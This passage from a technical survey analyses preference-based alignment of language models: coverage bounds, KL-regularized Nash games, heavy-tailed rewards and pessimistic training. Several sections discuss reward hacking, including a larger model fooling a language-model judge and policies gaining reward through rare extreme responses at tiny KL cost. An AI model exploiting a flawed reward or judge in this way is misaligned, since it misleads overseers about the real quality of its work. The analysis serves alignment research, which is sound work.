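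For real preference models, the worst error is too large for this bound to be useful. Formenti and colleagues tested the average prediction of five preference models on 37,614 new comparisons, and it disagreed with the label from a language-model judge 24.3% of the time. It still disagreed 8% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the five models agreed most closely. Each of their reversals with a true margin above 0.3, described earlier, is an error of more than 0.3 in the predicted probability. Exploitability cannot exceed 0.5, so a bound that allows for an error that large guarantees almost nothing.

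### When errors are small only on average

Training controls the average error on the data, not the largest error. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the two responses in each comparison come independently from a distribution $\mu$. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error on such pairs:

$$\bar\varepsilon^{\,2} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\big(\hat P(y\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big)^2\big].$$

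To transfer this to two other policies, weight each pair by how much more often the policies produce it than $\mu$ does, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\big|\hat P(\pi\succ\pi') - P(\pi\succ\pi')\big| \;\le\; \bar\varepsilon\,\sqrt{C(\pi)\,C(\pi')}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big].$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures coverage, that is, how well the data represent the policy's responses. It is 1 when $\pi=\mu$ and grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. A policy that always gives the response $y$ has $C=1/\mu(y)$. Since the strongest competitor can always be a single response, the exploitability bound becomes

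$$\mathrm{Expl}_P(\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P}(\pi) + \bar\varepsilon\,\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\max_{y'}\frac{1}{\mu(y')}}.$$

A small error bound therefore requires good coverage of the opponent as well as the policy. Suppose D makes up 1% of the responses in the data and A, B and C 33% each. The model that overrates D is wrong on only 2% of pairs, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.056. The even mixture of A, B and C has almost perfect coverage, with $C=1.01$, so its predicted win rate against a similarly well-covered policy can be off by at most 0.057. Against "always D", where $C=100$, the limit is 0.57, and the actual error is 0.4. This is why the true minimax winner loses to D under $\hat P$, even though its own responses are abundant in the data.

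A reward makes the problem easier because differences in reward add up. If we know how each of two policies compares with the reference policy, we know how they compare with each other. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this fact to bound the error of a reward learned from the reference policy's responses. The multiplier on the error is about $\sqrt{C(\pi)}+\sqrt{C(\pi')}$, compared with $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,C(\pi')}$ for a preference relation. When both coefficients are 100, these multipliers are 20 and 100. With a suitable algorithm, the data only need to cover one good policy for the learned policy to be nearly as good. Preferences do not add up this way, so the data must support each comparison between the policy and a competitor.

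### Why data on the winner alone are not enough

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, prove that covering only the equilibrium is insufficient. They use two games, $R_1$ and $R_2$, in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. Each cell below gives the entry in $R_1$ first and the entry in $R_2$ second:

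| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Row 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| Row 3 | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The equilibrium is row 2 against column 2 in $R_1$ and row 3 against column 3 in $R_2$. The dataset contains only these two entries, and both are 0 in both games, so no algorithm can distinguish the two games from the data, even if the observations are repeated.

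Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the two players give to row $i$ and column $i$. The duality gap is $2-p_2-q_2$ in $R_1$ and $p_1+p_2+q_1+q_2$ in $R_2$. Their sum is $2+p_1+q_1$, which is at least 2, so whatever the algorithm returns has a gap of at least 1 in at least one of the games.

The payoffs are not antisymmetric, so they don't describe preferences as they stand. Replacing the 0.5 in $R_1$ with 0 and the middle entry in the top row of $R_2$ with −1 fixes this without affecting the data or the gaps. Each entry is then twice a margin. In the first relation, response 2 always beats the other two, and in the second, response 3 does. A policy with probabilities $p_i$ has an exploitability of $(1-p_2)/2$ under the first and $(1-p_3)/2$ under the second. These add up to at least one half, so one of them is at least 0.25.

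The repaired example also shows that when a single response is the winner, covering the equilibrium means comparing that response with itself. This comparison is a tie under every preference relation, so it provides no information.

The problem remains when annotators compare different responses. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which always tie, and no examples of a third response, $y_3$. The data fit two possible worlds. In the first, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ with probability 0.75 and $y_3$ always beats $y_2$. In the second, $y_1$ and $y_2$ swap roles. Always giving $y_1$ is a minimax winner in the first world, and always giving $y_2$ is one in the second. Both responses are common in the data. But a policy that gives $y_3$ a share $c$ loses to the winning response by $c/4$ in each world, and its average loss to $y_3$ over the two worlds is at least $(1-c)/8$. At least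 one of these losses is $1/12$ or more, so no policy has an exploitability below $1/12$ in both worlds.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a general result of this kind for preference relations. There are two relations and a data-collecting policy such that a minimax winner of each relation never gives a response more than twice the probability it has in the data. Even an algorithm that knows the truth is one of these two relations has an expected exploitability of at least $1/32$ under one of them, however many comparisons it sees. (The paper gives the figure as $1/8$, because it measures preferences by $2P-1$ and its duality gap is four times exploitability.)

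Comparing the winner with every alternative is enough. In the first repaired relation, that means comparing response 2 with responses 1 and 3, and the result for 1 against 3 is irrelevant. If one of 100 responses is the winner, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are enough to confirm it. In the setting of Zhong and colleagues, the bound on the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{1+n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the number of observations of the rarest of these pairs. They also prove a lower bound showing that weaker coverage is not enough in general. This coverage is difficult to arrange in practice because whoever collects the data does not yet know which response is the winner.

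### How many comparisons are needed

Ye and colleagues give rates for the game in which both players pay a KL penalty. They assume that the true relation belongs to a finite set $\mathcal P$ of candidates. From $n$ existing comparisons, their algorithm finds a policy whose exploitability in this game is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$4\sqrt{2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}\;\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

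Here $C$ compares a candidate preference model's squared average error, when the equilibrium policy faces a competitor, with its mean squared error on the data, for the worst-case competitor and candidate. The algorithm is pessimistic, so it evaluates each policy under the least favourable preferences that still fit the data. The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium policy, not the policy that training produces.

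The bound is loose even in good conditions. With $\log|\mathcal P|=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 comparisons, it is 0.18 if $C=1$ and 0.57 if $C=10$. Without the KL penalty, exploitability cannot exceed 0.5, so a bound of 0.57 would guarantee nothing.

For language models, Ye and colleagues expect $C$ to be extremely large. They cite an earlier training run in which the average ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models of different sizes. These numbers may exaggerate the problem, because probability ratios ignore any relation between responses. The coefficient $C$ counts only errors that a candidate can make on new pairs while still fitting the old ones, and a model that generalizes well makes fewer of these. Probability ratios therefore give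 no useful limit on $C$, and its actual size remains unclear.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* obtains a bound that also falls like $1/\sqrt n$, under a milder condition on competitors. The data only need to cover some competitor that does nearly as well against the policy its algorithm returns as the strongest competitor does. The condition can therefore hold even if an unusual response beats the policy, as long as a common response beats it by almost as much. It fails in the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, because only the missing response can beat a policy that mixes the other two.

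The alternative is to collect new comparisons during training. In the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues, the main policy plays the equilibrium under the current $\hat P$. A second policy looks for responses whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain, and the judge then compares the two policies' answers. To reach an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in the penalized game, the algorithm needs $T$ rounds of

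$$m = \frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons each, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many comparisons. The number of rounds depends on how often new pairs can still reveal large errors in a model that fits all the earlier ones. The theorem guarantees only that one of the rounds produces a good policy, and the algorithm picks it with a validation set.

The practical version ran for three rounds. Instead of searching for uncertainty, it used a simpler method, sampling four answers from the main policy and keeping the best. The resulting policy won 78% of comparisons with a policy that Ye and colleagues had trained on a fixed dataset, as judged by the preference model that had labelled the data. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data policy. Part of the gain may come from extra labels,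 since choosing the best of four answers takes several comparisons per prompt.

### The cost of dropping the reward assumption

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less on its data distribution than a reward model does. This is correct at the ideal optimum, because the cross-entropy loss has a separate term for each pair in the data, and each term is smallest when $\hat P=P$, however often the pair appears.

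With finite data, the distribution of responses determines which estimates are accurate. If D makes up 1% of responses, 1,000 comparisons include about 218 between A and B and only about 7 between A and D. Estimating each pair by its observed frequency gives a standard error of about 0.03 for A and B and about 0.16 for A and D. If the four responses were equally common, each pair would have 125 comparisons and a standard error of about 0.04.

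Even with unlimited data, a restricted preference model can depend on the distribution of training pairs. A two-coordinate embedding cannot represent both the cycle and D's losses, so the best fit balances the errors on each according to how common each pair is. The claim of Munos and colleagues therefore applies to a model flexible enough to match every pair.

That flexibility has a price when a reward does exist. Formenti and colleagues illustrate it with $K$ responses whose true preferences are $P(y_i\succ y_j)=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$. Annotators compare each of the $M=K(K-1)/2$ pairs $n$ times. One estimator uses the observed frequency for each pair. The other estimates each response's reward from its average margin over all its comparisons, and then subtracts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest errors satisfy

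$$\text{separate pairs: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \text{reward: } \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}.$$

The bound for separate pairs is larger than the bound for the reward estimator by a factor of order $\sqrt K$, because the reward estimator pools $K-1$ comparisons for each response. For $K=100$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.25 for separate pairs and 0.04 for the reward estimator. The estimator for separate pairs would need about 37 times as many annotations to reach the same bound as the reward estimator.

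This calculation compares upper bounds and assumes that the reward model is exactly right. When the preferences contain a cycle, the reward estimator has an error that more data cannot remove. In the running example, it keeps predicting 0.5 for A against B, which is off by 0.2. By the bound above, 69 comparisons per pair are enough to bring every separate estimate within 0.2 of its true value with 95% probability. Beyond that point, the reward model's bias outweighs the benefit of pooling data across pairs.

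Practical preference models also pool information across responses, because one network processes them all. This may be why the pairwise model of Ye and colleagues needed no more data than the reward model to reach the same accuracy. The hybrid model pools information more explicitly, using a reward for the transitive part of the preferences and vectors for the rest. In Huang and colleagues' tests on synthetic data that mixed rankings with cycles, the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a pure embedding.

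## Anchoring the policy to a reference

Most methods penalize a policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is often the model that wrote the responses in the preference data. They do this because the learned preferences are usually most accurate near the reference policy. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow the learned preferences, whether they are right or wrong, but does not correct them.

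### The regularized game

Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty of RLHF to the preference game. When policy $\pi$ plays against $\pi'$, its payoff is

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each player's payoff subtracts a penalty for that player's divergence from the reference and adds the other player's penalty. The two payoffs still sum to 1, and a policy still scores one half against itself.

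Against a fixed opponent $\pi'$, this is the IPO objective, so the best reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi')/\tau}$. At the equilibrium $\pi_\tau$ the opponent plays the same policy, which gives

$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_\tau)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{P(y'\succ\pi_\tau)/\tau}.$$

Unlike the RLHF solution, this equation defines the policy only implicitly, because the win rates on the right depend on the policy itself. Horwitz and colleagues call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for an equilibrium in which players favour better options but don't always choose the best one.

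An equilibrium exists because each player's payoff is a concave function of its own policy: the win rate is linear and the KL divergence is convex. To see that there is only one, suppose that $u$ and $v$ both satisfy the condition. Taking logarithms, $\tau\log(u(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ equals $P(y\succ u)$ plus a constant. Averaging over $u$ and subtracting the average over $v$ removes the constant and leaves $\tfrac12-P(v\succ u)$ on the right. The same steps for $v$ leave $P(u\succ v)-\tfrac12$. The difference between the two equations is

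$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,v)+\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,u)\big] = 1 - P(v\succ u) - P(u\succ v) = 0,$$

so $u=v$. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness in essentially this way, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* relies on the same two-way divergence.

The penalty also removes the minimax winner's sensitivity to near-copies. In the earlier example, A′ took all of A's probability because it beat A 51% of the time. If the reference gives A and A′ equal weight, the regularized equilibrium with $\tau=0.1$ gives A′ only about 3% more probability than A.

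### What the penalty guarantees under the learned model

Training uses $\hat P$, so let $\hat\pi_\tau$ be the regularized equilibrium under the learned preferences. Putting the reference in place of $v$ in the calculation above gives an exact relation:

$$\hat P(\hat\pi_\tau\succ\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tfrac12 = \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\hat\pi_\tau)\big].$$

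The equilibrium therefore beats the reference by a margin of at least $\tau$ times its divergence from the reference. This margin cannot exceed one half, so the divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 for $\tau=0.1$.

The probability of any individual response also can't rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ relative to the reference. This is because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so each factor $e^{\hat P(y\succ\hat\pi_\tau)/\tau}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\tau}$, and so does their average $Z$. The limit is weak, since at $\tau=0.1$ it is a factor of about 22,000, which would allow a kind of answer that the reference gives once in 22,000 attempts to become the usual one.

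The guarantee against other competitors is weaker than the minimax winner's. The equilibrium scores at least one half against every $\pi'$ once the penalties count, so

$$\hat P(\hat\pi_\tau\succ\pi') \ge \tfrac12 - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a competitor whose divergence is 1 wins at most 60% of comparisons. A competitor that always gives one long text may have a divergence in the hundreds, in which case the bound does not limit how often it wins.

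### How far errors can move the equilibrium

These guarantees concern the learned preference $\hat P$. The policy is guaranteed to beat the reference under the true preference only if the learned win rate between the two is off by less than the learned margin. If the compared responses come from the reference, the previous section's coverage bound limits this error to $\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi_\tau)}$, and the penalty keeps $C(\hat\pi_\tau)$ below $e^{1/\tau}$. This supports using the policy that produced the data as the reference. But at $\tau=0.1$ the worst-case bound is still about $148\,\bar\varepsilon$, which is informative only when the average error $\bar\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003.

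The uniqueness calculation implies a bound on how far the equilibrium can move. This bound is derived here and is not a published result. Suppose every learned probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and let $\pi_\tau$ be the equilibrium under the true preferences.

1. Repeat the calculation with $\hat\pi_\tau$ for $u$ and $\pi_\tau$ for $v$, each with its own preference relation. The right side is no longer zero:
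$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\hat\pi_\tau)\big] = \hat P(\hat\pi_\tau\succ\pi_\tau)-P(\hat\pi_\tau\succ\pi_\tau).$$

2. Let $\delta=\sum_y|\hat\pi_\tau(y)-\pi_\tau(y)|$ be the total absolute change in probability. Both relations give exactly one half when $\pi_\tau$ plays itself. Changing the first player's policy from $\pi_\tau$ to $\hat\pi_\tau$ can therefore create an error of at most $\varepsilon\delta$.

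3. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least $\delta^2/2$. Hence $\tau\delta^2\le\varepsilon\delta$, and
$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the total change $\delta$ is at most 0.2, so at most a tenth of the probability moves to other responses. But $\delta$ cannot exceed 2 in any case, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $2\tau$. For $\tau=0.1$ that threshold is an error of 0.2, and the preference models that Formenti and colleagues tested had errors above 0.3 on some pairs.

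### The running example and the choice of $\tau$

Suppose the reference gives A, B and C a probability of 0.3 each and D 0.1. As before, the learned model overrates D, giving it a 0.6 probability of beating each of the others. A, B and C are symmetric, so they keep equal shares. D's learned win rate against such a policy is 0.1 higher than theirs, whatever D's share. Under the penalty, the odds of D therefore rise from $1/9$ to $e^{0.1/\tau}/9$.

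| $\tau$ | Probability of D | KL from the reference | Learned win rate over the reference | True win rate over the reference | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| No penalty | 1 | 2.30 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Under the true preferences, the equilibrium at $\tau=0.1$ would give D a probability of only 0.6%. The error in $\hat P$ thus changes the probabilities by a total of 0.45 in absolute value. The bound of $\varepsilon/\tau=4$ is useless here.

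Under the true preferences, the policy loses to the reference at every $\tau$, though at $\tau=1$ the loss is too small to show in the table. The learned model moves the policy only toward D, which is harmful, and the penalty can shrink that move but not reverse it.

Training usually mixes good changes with bad ones. Suppose there is also a poor response E, which loses to each of the others nine times in ten under both $P$ and $\hat P$. Let the reference give A, B and C 20% each, D 10% and E 30%. At $\tau=1$, the equilibrium's true win rate against the reference, measured under $P$, is 53%. It peaks at 59% near $\tau=0.15$, where E has almost disappeared and D has a probability of 23%. It falls to 45% at $\tau=0.02$, because D then dominates. The learned win rate, measured under $\hat P$, keeps rising as $\tau$ falls, from 53% to 61% to 68%. It therefore doesn't show where the true win rate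 peaks, and finding the best $\tau$ requires new judgments from the people whose preferences count.

A penalty that is too strong also preserves the reference's faults. In the four-response example, $\tau=1$ would leave D at 7.6% even with perfect preferences.

Experiments with rewards show the same trade-off. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from either a rule that checks the answer or a language model that scores it from 1 to 5. The table gives their accuracy on test problems.

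| Training signal | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the larger model could fool the judge, but it reduced accuracy when the training signal was reliable. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent language models were trained on rule-based rewards without a KL penalty. Their alternative, a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, beat the KL penalty in all four settings.

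### Bounded payoffs and heavy-tailed rewards

As with IPO, the payoff in the preference game is bounded, whereas a reward may have no upper limit. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and the first is preferred with probability $q$, the preference game multiplies the first response's odds by $e^{(q-1/2)/\tau}$, while training on an exact Bradley-Terry reward multiplies them by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\tau}$. Setting $\tau=0.1$ for the game and $\tau=0.4$ for the reward puts the two on the same scale near $q=1/2$. The factors are then 2.7 and 2.8 for $q=0.6$, but 134 and about 98,000 for $q=0.99$.

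An unbounded reward can make the KL penalty ineffective. A reward is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the extreme values come from errors in the reward, that policy may be truly no better than the reference.

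A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference in KL divergence by rarely producing responses with extreme rewards. Suppose that under the reference a reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t\ge1$. A policy that gives responses with rewards above 1,000 once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 1.5 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.013. If it instead gives responses with rewards above a million once in a million attempts, it gains the same amount at a divergence of only 0.00003. By contrast, changing one response in 1,000 can raise a win rate by at most 0.001.

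The proof does not show that current reward models behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

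A later paper changes the penalty instead of the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigg[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\bigg], \qquad \alpha>1,$$

which charges more for large probability ratios and approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. They prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward, for a broad class of heavy tails. For $\alpha=2$ it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ for data from the reference. In the example above, $D_2$ rises from 6.9 to 13.8 as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme responses, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

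Zhang and colleagues likewise found that common reward models look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the rewards to powers of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of the responses. With a KL penalty, the training reward and the score from a stronger reward model then stopped rising together, and higher values of $\alpha$ reduced the problem. *RSPO* (2025) extends the preference game to other convex penalties, so the KL penalty can be replaced there too.

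The preference game is protected because its payoffs are bounded, and clipping a reward to the range from 0 to 1 gives the same protection. Kwa and colleagues note that the bound has to apply to each response, since bounding only the average reward does not help. A preference game can lose this protection if its payoffs are unbounded. *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of a preference as the payoff, and has to assume that the log-odds are bounded.

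However, bounded payoffs do not prevent hacking. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment could give at most 5 points, and accuracy still fell to 1.9%. In the running example, D reaches 94% even though no payoff exceeds 1.

### Fixed and moving references

Some training runs periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If the run maximizes a reward, each round multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimum after $i$ rounds is therefore the same as in a single run with penalty weight $\tau/i$.

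In the preference game, the win rates change from round to round, so this rule does not hold in general. It holds in the running example because D's learned lead is always 0.1. With $\tau=0.1$, D's probability goes from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and finally 94%, the same probability that a single run with $\tau=0.02$ reaches. The bounds above apply only within a round. Over $k$ rounds, the limit on the change in a response's probability grows to $e^{k/\tau}$.

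Repeated resets lead toward the minimax winner of the learned game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that each new regularized equilibrium is strictly closer to an unregularized one. For the preference game this takes one line. If $w$ is a minimax winner under $\hat P$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy after round $k$, the equilibrium condition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)+\frac{\hat P(w\succ\pi_{k+1})-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

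The last term is never negative, because $w$ never loses, and the divergence between rounds is positive until the policy stops changing. Resetting the reference therefore removes the distortion that a fixed reference causes if $\hat P$ is accurate, but if $\hat P$ overrates D, it also removes the protection that a fixed reference provides.

As with repeated best replies, a policy can win every round and still lose to the original policy. Suppose only A, B and C are available, $\hat P$ is exact, $\tau=0.1$, and training starts close to the even mixture. The policy then spirals inward, turning by about 49 degrees per round. After four rounds it has turned more than 180 degrees and narrowly loses to the starting policy, even though its exploitability has fallen by about four fifths.

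Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can help more than the theory suggests. They trained summarization models on a learned reward and had a larger reward model judge the results against reference summaries. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the win rate was 62.2% with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% with resets, and no fixed penalty weight did as well. Since the optimum after several resets is also the optimum for some smaller weight, the advantage must come from the path training takes. They attribute it to resets leading the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model is more accurate. However, resets made almost no difference for the largest Qwen model on this task, and on general instructions they did worse than a fixed penalty for two of three model sizes.

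A method can also use both kinds of anchor. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original reference in the objective and adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent policy. The second penalty stabilizes training without changing the equilibrium that training approaches.

### Distance is not uncertainty

The KL penalty depends only on the two policies, not on how well the data support the learned preferences. If we replace D with a response G that really does beat A, B and C 60% of the time, and thousands of comparisons confirm it, the equilibrium under the same reference weights still gives G the share it gave D, 23% at $\tau=0.1$, so the penalty restrains a well-supported improvement as much as an error. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, makes a similar point about rewards. When two samples are equally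 likely under the reference, their odds relative to each other after training depend only on the learned reward, so a misranked sample gains as much as a correctly ranked one.

A large divergence can also be harmless. If the reference opens its answers in two equally likely ways and the new policy always uses one of them, that change alone produces a divergence of 0.69, compared with only 0.07 for raising D from 10% to 23%.

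With enough of the right data, a KL penalty can still be sufficient. In *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, Chen and Zhang (2026) fit the payoffs by least squares and compute the regularized equilibrium without estimating uncertainty. They prove that its exploitability in the regularized game shrinks like $1/n$ with the number of observations $n$, provided the data cover every response against the reference's own responses. One can check this condition in advance, unlike coverage of an unknown equilibrium.

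The constants in the bound are large, though. When the data come from the reference, one of them is the inverse of the smallest reference probability, which is 10 in the running example but enormous for a language model. Another is $e^{2/\tau}$ for two players, or about 485 million at $\tau=0.1$. When there is too little data for the bound to help, the penalty needs to depend on how uncertain each comparison is, as well as on distance from the reference.

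## Hedging against preferences the data do not settle

Pessimism is more selective than a KL penalty. It trains the policy for the least favourable preference relation that fits the data. The relations that fit differ little on comparisons that many annotators have made, but they can rank two responses in either order if nobody has compared them.

### The unseen response

Let the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ contain every relation $Q$ whose cross-entropy on the data is within some slack of the best fit $\hat P$. The slack should be large enough for the set to include the true relation $P$. The pessimistic game, without KL penalties, is

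$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;Q(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The same idea works well with rewards. A response missing from the data might have a low reward, so the worst case assigns it one and the policy avoids it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward needs no KL penalty. Without the penalty, training can reach good policies far from the reference that the penalty would have excluded.

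With preferences, pessimism can have the opposite effect. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and the data contain no comparisons with $y_3$. If the opponent plays $y_3$, the worst case is that $y_3$ beats both of the others. The policy can then only tie, by also playing $y_3$, and a tie counts as half a win, so its win rate is $\pi(y_3)/2$. If the opponent plays $y_1$, the worst case is that $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and the win rate is $\pi(y_1)/2$. The best policy plays $y_1$ and $y_3$ with probability 1/2 each. Its worst-case win rate is 0.25, compared with zero for always playing $y_1$.

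Half of the policy's answers are therefore ones about which the data contain no information. If $y_3$ is in fact bad and always loses to $y_1$, then "always $y_1$" beats this policy 75% of the time. (The paper's formula would give 100%, but $y_1$ only ties with itself.)

The policy hedges here because the opponent may choose the unseen response, whereas a pessimistic reward compares the policy with a fixed standard. A reward-based method would hedge in the same way if it minimized the worst-case loss to any competitor and the reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_3$ could be equally large in either direction.

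A KL penalty on the opponent weakens the effect but may not remove it. Each unseen response may be very rare under the reference, but the opponent can spread its probability over all of them. If their total reference probability is $q$, the penalty is only $\tau\log(1/q)$.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose the data settle all comparisons among A, B and C but none involving D. Unrestricted pessimism gives D half the probability and A, B and C a sixth each. If the opponent may not play D, the solution is the even mixture of A, B and C. The table compares these policies with one trained on a learned model that gives D a 0.6 chance of beating each of the others.

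| Policy | Exploitability if D truly wins 20% against each | Exploitability if D truly wins 60% against each |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned model: always D | 0.3 | 0 |
| Unrestricted pessimism: D half the time | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Opponent may not play D: never D | 0 | 0.1 |

A little data on D can change its share. If D's chance of beating each of the others lies between $l$ and $u$, and this range contains one half, unrestricted pessimism gives D a share of $(u-\tfrac12)/(u-l)$. For a range from 0.1 to 0.6, this is 20%. D's share falls to zero once the data rule out a win rate of one half or more.

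### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues propose limiting the opponent to policies that the data cover. For a constant $C\ge1$, any two covered policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[(Q_1-Q_2)^2\big]\;\le\;C\;\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[(Q_1-Q_2)^2\big]\quad\text{for all }Q_1,Q_2\in\mathcal U,$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are evaluated at the pair $(y,y')$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses in the data. In other words, relations that agree on the data must also roughly agree on comparisons between covered policies. Policies that never give a response more than $\sqrt C$ times its probability in the data always meet this condition.

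Let $\hat\pi$ be the solution of the pessimistic game with a covered opponent. If $\mathcal U$ contains the true relation, then for every covered policy $\pi$

$$P(\hat\pi\succ\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the average absolute difference between any two relations in $\mathcal U$ on pairs drawn from the data policy.

The proof compares $\hat\pi$ with $q$, the policy that would be the minimax winner among covered policies if we knew $P$. The true win rate of $\hat\pi$ against a covered opponent is at least its worst-case win rate, which is at least the worst-case win rate of $q$ because $\hat\pi$ has the best one. The true win rate of $q$ against covered opponents is at least one half, and by the coverage condition its worst-case win rate is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ lower. This last step uses the fact that the squared difference between two probabilities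 is never larger than the difference, and it shows that the factor of 2 in the published bound is unnecessary.

The guarantee still requires a very small $\varepsilon$. With $C=4$, which allows policies that double the probability of any response, guaranteeing a 45% win rate requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.0006, or below 0.0002 with the published factor.

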